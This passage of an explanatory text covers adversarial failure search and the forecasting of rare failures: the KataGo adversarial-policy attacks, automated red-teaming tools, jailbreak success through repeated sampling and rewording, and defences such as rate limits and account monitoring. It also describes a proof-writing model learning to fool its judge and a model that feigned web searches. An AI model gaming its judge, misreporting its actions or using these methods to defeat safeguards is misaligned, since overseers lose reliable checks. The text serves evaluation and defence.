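The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is. Random noise spreads over 150,528 directions, and hardly any of it points towards the boundary. A searcher who finds the direction towards the boundary can put the whole change into it. A random change of length 4.66s, twice as long as the searcher needs, typically moves the picture only about 0.012s towards or away from the boundary.

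Making errors under noise much rarer moves the nearest error only a little farther away. The distance is 4.75s when one in a million noisy copies causes an error, and 6.0s when one in a billion does.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. For each picture, they found the amount of noise that made the classifier wrong 1% of the time, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The largest departure was in a model trained on pictures that a search program had altered to fool it, where the errors were further away than predicted.

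For a single picture, the distance to an error can differ a lot from the formula's prediction. The model labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle", with noise of length about 31. The formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at only 0.024.

A related theorem holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model mislabels at least 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 2.33s of an error. No boundary shape puts errors farther from the typical noisy copy than a flat one does. The theorem doesn't guarantee an error near the clean picture, because it only covers distances from the noisy copies.

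Many of these nearby errors involve pictures that would never occur naturally. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial classification task that let them restrict the search to pictures the task might produce. This removed 90% of the errors that an unrestricted search found, and most of the rest were borderline cases that a person would also find difficult. An attacker who can change every pixel therefore has far more failures to choose from than one who can only pick among natural pictures.

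Noise can also help evaluators check a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had turned out to disrupt gradient searches without removing the errors. None of them reduced the error rate under noise, which an evaluator could have noticed without designing a better attack.

### Finding groups of failures

A single failing input is useful to someone who can send it again. A description of a whole group of failing inputs is more useful, because people can write new members of the group that a developer hasn't seen. Evaluators look for such groups in four steps:

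1. Collect inputs on which the model failed, and cluster similar ones together.
2. Describe what the inputs in a cluster have in common.
3. Write fresh inputs that fit the description.
4. Measure the model's failure rate on them.

The fresh test is essential because the evaluator collected only failures, so every cluster has a failure rate of 100%. The model may have failed on the inputs in a cluster by chance, as with the earlier questions about bridges.

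A description can also be too broad. Suppose a model fails on eight questions about time zones. It might fail on 12% of fresh time zone questions but 70% of those in which the date changes, so the narrower description predicts failure better. The evaluator should also ask whoever wrote the fresh questions for some that don't fit the description. If the model fails on 40% of the questions that fit and 38% of those that don't, the writer probably just writes hard questions.

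Some errors cluster strongly. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) trained filters to recognise mistakes as a model writes. On a task involving code in MLIR, a language used inside compilers, three filters caught 51.7% of the errors made by Qwen-7B, a small model. One of them, which looked for three operations that don't exist in MLIR, caught 35% of the errors on its own. The filters check the model's output, so someone choosing inputs would still have to work out which requests lead the model to use the nonexistent operations.

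*FailureScope* (2026) sorted 1,253 hard tasks into 25 groups, mainly by which of 18 models failed on them. These groups were more coherent than those made by clustering the tasks' text. However, nobody knows which models fail on a new task until someone runs it on them. The method therefore helps explain known failures, but a forecaster still needs a description in words to pick new tasks that are likely to cause failures.

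Language models can now carry out most of the search for inputs that make a model fail. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) instructs a language model to group failures by cause instead of topic. The description of each group has to be precise enough for another program to generate more failures without seeing the original example.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, automated the search as well. A language model, GPT-5.2, starts with questions from a benchmark and writes new ones, using web search and a Python interpreter to establish the right answers. It can move to a new topic or vary an existing question. To decide which earlier question to build on, the program gives each question v the score

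failure rate among its variants + β × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of variants of v tried so far, N is the number tried for all the questions it is choosing between, and β sets how much the program explores.

Suppose β is 1 and the program is choosing between two questions. It has tried 20 variants of the first, and ten made the model fail. It has tried two variants of the second, and neither did. The first question scores about 0.89 and the second about 1.24, so the program tries the second again. If two more variants of the second produce no failures, its score falls just below that of the first, and the program switches back.

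The program then clusters the failures. A language model describes each cluster based on typical failures and failures from the cluster's edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The pairs help the describing model determine where the cluster ends.

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, starting from five benchmarks. The models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong, and a test question cost less than $0.10. With Llama 3.1 8B, error rates were between 71% and 90%, compared with 38% to 67% for an earlier automated method. For four models, the researchers also compared the number of clusters with the number found among failures on the existing benchmarks:

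| Model | Clusters from benchmarks | Clusters from ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 |

The error rates show that the search is efficient, but they don't measure how often a model fails on the groups of questions it describes, because the program deliberately wrote more questions like those that had already caused failures. Measuring a group's failure rate would require writing questions from its description alone and counting the right answers too. GPT-5.2 also judged the answers, so its mistakes could affect the results, although Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed the quality of the questions and the judging.

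Automated searches often rediscover known problems. *STELLAR* (2026) reports nine types of failure that search programs found in NaviQA-II, a language model application. An expert on the application considered all nine realistic. Testers had already seen six of them often and a seventh in a different form, so two were new.

### How an adversary beat KataGo

The board game Go provides an unusually clear example of a system that performs extremely well on average but has a failure that an opponent can cause at will. Two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

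KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a copy of KataGo whose network did not change. The adversary trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. A Go program normally plans ahead as if its opponent would choose the same moves it would. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position, but the attack did not use its internal parameters.

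The adversary began with a random network, which would have lost almost every game against the full KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early, weaker version. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they switched to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

The first adversary used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

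They repeated the training against the protected KataGo, this time using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The new adversary found a different weakness, which also worked without the added rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps defend KataGo, but at 10 million visits it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so few people could use this defence.

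The adversary wins by forming a small group of stones and letting KataGo surround it. The adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from the outside and captures the whole ring. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

KataGo can beat professionals but loses to the adversary, which plays Go badly and loses to amateurs far weaker than KataGo. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness, because those opponents rarely produced the positions that it misjudges. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that self-play is responsible. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

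### Using the attack on other programs

An input transfers when it was found by testing one model and also succeeds against another. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was still planning as if its opponent were KataGo, and a player this weak would normally have no chance against either program.

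People transferred the attack to other Go programs much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

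A description of the weakness was thus more useful against other programs than the adversary's exact moves. A person who understands that these programs misjudge large rings can create a new ring in each game and adapt to the opponent's replies. Pelrine's games were also a new test of the description, and the programs showed the weakness again.

An altered picture that fools one image classifier can also fool another. Attackers exploit this transfer by using gradients from a model they own to build a picture that fools it, then sending the picture to the target. Zheng and colleagues found that such pictures transfer better between models trained in the same way, and that attackers who can see the target's scores need fewer queries if they use a second model as a guide.

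An attack that works on one model may fail on another, even a closely related one. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary that beat the latest version of KataGo also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a still earlier one. Unlike the shared errors on exam questions described earlier, a failure found by search may depend on a detail that only the attacked version has.

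### Three attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded to the attack by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary later won none of 50 games against the improved KataGo, even when KataGo used just 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

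Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two others:

- **Training on attack positions.** They attacked versions from December 2023 and May 2024, by which time KataGo had more than twice as much of this training.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** They trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.
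- **A different kind of network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes nearby parts of the board together and might therefore misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
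|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

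In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. All the other adversaries in the table capture rings, though the rings differ in size and in the stones they surround. A human player could handle these variants about equally well, but the defended programs had not learned a general rule that covered them all.

The defences did make attacks harder. When the program that had been through nine rounds searched more, the separately trained adversary's win rate against it fell from 81% to 4%. But this adversary had used less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program. The adversary from the ninth round had used 26% as much, and it still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

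The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy". In the nine-round experiment, the program soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training against. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a Go program might become fully robust if researchers found ways to produce many different attacks with less computing power, or if the program learned more from each one.

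A model that resists every known attack may still fail when an adversary trains a new attack against it, so a good test lets the evaluator search again after the developer has finished the defence. The evaluator should also report how much computing power the search used, because a search that stops early may miss failures that exist.

### When training does the searching

The Go adversary found rings because training rewarded wins, though nobody had told it to look for them. Other training processes can find a model's failures without anyone intending it, particularly when a second model provides the reward.

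Suppose a developer trains a model to write mathematical proofs. People can't check every proof, so a learned judge, itself a trained model, accepts or rejects them, and training makes accepted kinds of proof more common. The judge accepts every good proof but also 1% of bad ones. The problems are so hard that, at first, only one proof in 1,000 is good:

| | Proofs written | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
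| Good | 100 | 100 |
| Bad | 99,900 | 999 |

The judge classifies 99% of these proofs correctly, but 91% of the proofs it accepts are bad, so the proof-writing model learns mostly from bad proofs.

The effect of further training depends on whether the judge's mistakes repeat. If the judge accepts any bad proof with an independent 1% probability each time, a bad proof receives on average a hundredth of the reward for a good one, so training still favours good proofs. But suppose the judge always accepts bad proofs that cite a certain impressive but irrelevant theorem. Such a proof receives as much reward as a good one and is much easier to write, so training will make it more common. If half of all proofs eventually use this trick, the same judge will be wrong about at least half of all proofs, even if it was wrong about only 1% of those the model wrote before this training.

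Training the proof-writing model works like a deliberate search, with the judge's decision as the score, and it can run for millions of proofs. The model can therefore find proofs that fool the judge without understanding the judge or intending to deceive it. A judge that stays frozen during training faces the same kind of search as the frozen KataGo did.

The developer can detect the problem by regularly having experts check a random sample of recently accepted proofs. Old test proofs won't reveal it, because the model wrote them before it learned the trick. The developer can then add the mistakes the experts find to the judge's training data. If learned judges behave like the Go programs, this will quickly stop the known trick, but the model may learn variants of it with further training, so the experts will need to keep checking new proofs after each repair.

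## Repeated attempts and forecasts of rare failures

A search program uses each answer to write a better input. An attacker can also ignore the answers and simply send the same request again. If the model fails on it with probability p, independently on each run, then

chance of at least one failure in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Model A fails 5% of the time on every input, so no selection rule can predict its failures. An attacker can still cause one without a prediction by trying repeatedly, with a 64% chance of at least one failure after 20 tries and 95% after 59.

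### What repeated attempts require

Repeated tries help an attacker only if each one gives the model a new chance to fail. Model B gives the same result every time, so trying again doesn't help. Tries also have to be cheap. If each try has probability p of producing a failure, the first failure takes 1/p tries on average. At one cent per try, a failure with p = 0.0001 therefore costs about $100. Finally, the attacker has to recognise the failure. Someone who wants a model to reveal a password can test each answer by logging in, but a pharmacist who asks the same dosage question 20 times may have no way to tell which answers are wrong.

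Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repeating a request raises the chance of a harmful answer. They sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. For each request, they took one answer at temperature 0, then sampled 10,000 at temperature 1. A judge model decided which answers were harmful.

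| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes matter more as the number of samples grows. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if the model never failed. The judge can't have erred that often on Olmo's answers, but it may have erred more often on other models' answers.

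### Why some inputs hold out so long

On a single input, the chance of having seen no failure shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. If each try has a 5% chance of failure, that chance is 0.6% after 100 tries. Over a large set of inputs, the share that have not yet failed often falls much more slowly. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues saw this pattern when models made repeated attempts at mathematics problems, and John Hughes and colleagues saw it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. In both cases the results roughly followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in tries divided the remaining share by about the same number.

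Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how exponential curves for single inputs can add up to a power law. In a simple case, p(x) varies between inputs with density a p^(a−1), where a is a positive constant. The share of inputs with p below any value z is then z^a. After n tries, most inputs with p well above 1/n have failed at least once, and most with p well below 1/n have not. The share that have never failed is therefore close to the share with p below 1/n, which is n^(−a). The exact calculation adds a constant:

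∫ (1 − p)^n a p^(a−1) dp ≈ Γ(1 + a) n^(−a),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and Γ is the gamma function. For a between 0 and 1, the constant is between 0.88 and 1.

With a = 0.5, about 9% of inputs have produced no failure after 100 tries, and about 0.9% have produced none after 10,000. The decline is this slow entirely because some inputs have very small p. If every input had the average p of 1/3, fewer than one in 10^17 would produce no failure in 100 tries.

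Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers got past its safeguards on every prompt within the permitted number of tries. It had no group of very resistant prompts, and the share of prompts that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law.

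An attacker who would accept any harmful answer can use the most vulnerable request, so these averages overstate the effort required. An attacker who needs a particular answer may have to use a resistant request. Some requests may never make the model fail. If 5% of inputs have p = 0, the curve eventually levels off at 5%, but this won't be visible after n tries if many inputs with p below 1/n have not yet produced a failure.

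### Forecasting a thousand tries from a hundred

An evaluator can use the power law to avoid running every try. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, counted how often each harmful request succeeded in n tries and fitted a beta distribution to the underlying probabilities. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that includes the density above. One of its parameters, α, sets how fast the remaining share falls:

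share never failed after N tries ≈ share never failed after n tries × (n/N)^α.

If 40% of requests have never produced a failure after 100 tries and α is 0.5, the forecast is that 13% will still have produced none after 1,000 tries. In tests of this method, forecasts from 100 tries of the share that had failed after 1,000 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler baseline was off by 12.04 points. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the same kind of distribution and reports forecasts at least as good as those of an earlier method that sorted success rates into bins.

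The number of tries can also change which attack looks most dangerous. Feng and colleagues found that an attack making small random changes to the text was less successful against GPT-4.1-mini than a competing attack on the first try, but more successful by the 15th. They warn that parameters fitted to one set of requests may be wrong for another.

### Forecasting the worst input

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to forecast how it will behave on inputs that nobody has sent yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given query shows a specified behaviour. This is p(x) when that behaviour counts as the failure. Even if no answer in a test shows the behaviour, the elicitation probabilities measure how close the model came to producing it.

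For a deployment of n queries, they forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when each is run once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

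The overall risk of failure across many queries can be high even when the riskiest single query is very unlikely to cause one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

To forecast these quantities, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). A probability of 0.001 has a score of about −1.9, and one of 0.5 has a score of about 0.4. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

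log S ≈ aψ + b,

which is a straight line. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend the line to rarer queries.

Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The magnitude of the exponent falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If the scores follow a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is 10^(−2.25), or about 0.006, and for the worst of 100,000 it is 10^(−1.69), or about 0.02. The forecast never exceeds 1, however far the line extends.

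The main tests used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the straight-line forecast with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of just the highest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

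| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For worst-query risk, the straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A developer therefore can't treat a factor of ten as a safety margin.

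Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error for worst-query risk fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, which means the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would exceed an elicitation probability of 0.5.

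### When future inputs differ from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The assumption held in their misuse tests because the same model wrote both sets of queries from the same instructions.

For ordinary users, the assumption may be close enough to true. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to predict the rate after release. Their forecasts, which covered three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, were mostly within a factor of two to five of the observed rate.

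The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect simulation, changes in what users sent would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error in any category. Overall, assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as the previous model worked about as well as the forecasts.

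Williams and colleagues count failures directly, so they can't measure very rare ones. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Extrapolating a line avoids this problem, but it relies on the highest scores in the evaluation resembling those in deployment.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be wrong even when the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If one query in 10,000 belongs to an especially risky kind, an evaluation of 1,000 queries will probably contain none, so the line will describe only the other queries, but a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten of the risky kind. The researchers tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would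 begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest deployment score for all 11 models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they randomly split a set of prompts into 250 for evaluation and 2,050 for deployment, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 powers of ten.

They also propose training the model to make the straight-line forecast more accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training against that risk directly. The result is promising, but the researchers designed the setting and had a known failure to train on.

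A more basic problem is that the forecast describes the best of n independent draws, while an adaptive adversary builds on earlier successes. Its queries therefore soon stop resembling those in the evaluation. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only adversaries who don't adapt.

Rewording alone can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated probability that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer was 0.0002 with the original wording and 0.45 with the most effective rewording. An attacker would need about 5,000 tries with the original wording, but could try all 25 rewordings five times each, for a total of 125 tries, and succeed at least 95% of the time.

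A developer could treat each complete run of a known attack program as one draw and forecast the best result from many runs. The assumption would then hold, but only while attackers kept using that program.

Angell and colleagues extended the forecasting method by estimating each query's risk from sampled whole answers instead of a fixed sentence. From 30% of the rewordings, they predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70% quite accurately. But this was an easy test of forecasting for new queries. Because they split the rewordings at random, almost every request in the second group also appeared in the first in different words. The second group was also little more than twice as large as the first.

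### Estimating rare outputs

An evaluator can also try to estimate a rare probability directly instead of extrapolating a trend. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on tokens that a model would output on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs from a stated distribution. Their methods could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually find no such input. They checked the estimates by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

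Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which the rare output is common, then weights the results to correct for the difference. If a phrase appears in one in a million of the original inputs but one in ten of the new ones, each appearance in the new sample gets a weight of 1/100,000. The correction is exact, but testers still have to find inputs that cause the output.

The other approach uses the model's internal numbers and doesn't require finding such an input. Wu and Hilton's best version splits the numbers from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat random sampling, but importance sampling gave better estimates. Wu and Hilton still see a use for the second approach when failures are too hard to find, as with the planted backdoors described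 earlier.

These experiments are far from a realistic test of a chatbot. The models had at most four layers, each input token was drawn independently of the others, and the rare event was a single output token at temperature 0. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also point out that importance sampling often found no relevant inputs and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton corrected such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu also found that combining the two parts tends to overestimate rare events, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. A developer who mainly fears underestimates might still prefer that method.

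Other researchers have moved to larger models. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a single request. They alter the model's internal activity to make such answers common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also estimates the probability of rare outputs.

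*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model behaves in a rare way, using only the model's answers. The method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts produce an answer over 1,000 tokens long, 10% of those produce one over 2,000, and 10% of those produce one over 4,000, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an answer over 4,000 tokens long. At each stage, the method creates new prompts by varying those that passed the previous stage. The paper applies it to excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 prompts. The prompts come from random numbers that a program converts into tokens, so the results can be used to compare models but don't show how often real users would see the behaviour.

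### What a defender can do

Limits on attempts work best against rare failures. If each try has a 0.0001 probability of success, an attacker who gets 100 tries has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker with 70 accounts, each allowed 100 tries, has about a 50% chance. Limits do little when the model fails more often. In the power-law example with a = 0.5, cutting the limit from 10,000 tries to 100 only reduces the share of inputs that fail at least once from 99% to 91%. A provider also can't limit attempts on a model that people run on their own computers.

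**Detection across an account** relies on the evidence that an attacker's failed attempts leave. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of being noticed by a monitor, which then closes the account. The attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account, and would need about six accounts on average to succeed once. But if the monitor also flags 0.1% of innocent requests, a user who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of losing their account. The provider can wait for several flags before acting, which protects innocent users but gives attackers more tries. Repeated copies of one request are easy to notice, although people whose requests were wrongly refused also resend them. Rewordings spread over many accounts are harder to connect.

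**Fixed outputs** remove the randomness between repeated attempts at the same input. The provider can store the first answer to each input and return it whenever someone sends that input again. Setting the temperature to zero is less reliable, because results can still vary. If the stored answer is an ordinary sample, the average failure rate doesn't change. Model A then becomes a Model B, whose failures are just as easy to find and can be reused.

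The low failure rates for single answers in the first table suggest that storing the most probable answer helps more than storing a random one. An attacker can still get a new answer by rewording the request. A provider could return the same answer to every wording of a request, but a program would have to decide which wordings mean the same thing, and an attacker could look for wordings it treats as different. Storing answers makes known failures easier to repair, since the provider can replace a bad answer as soon as someone reports it.
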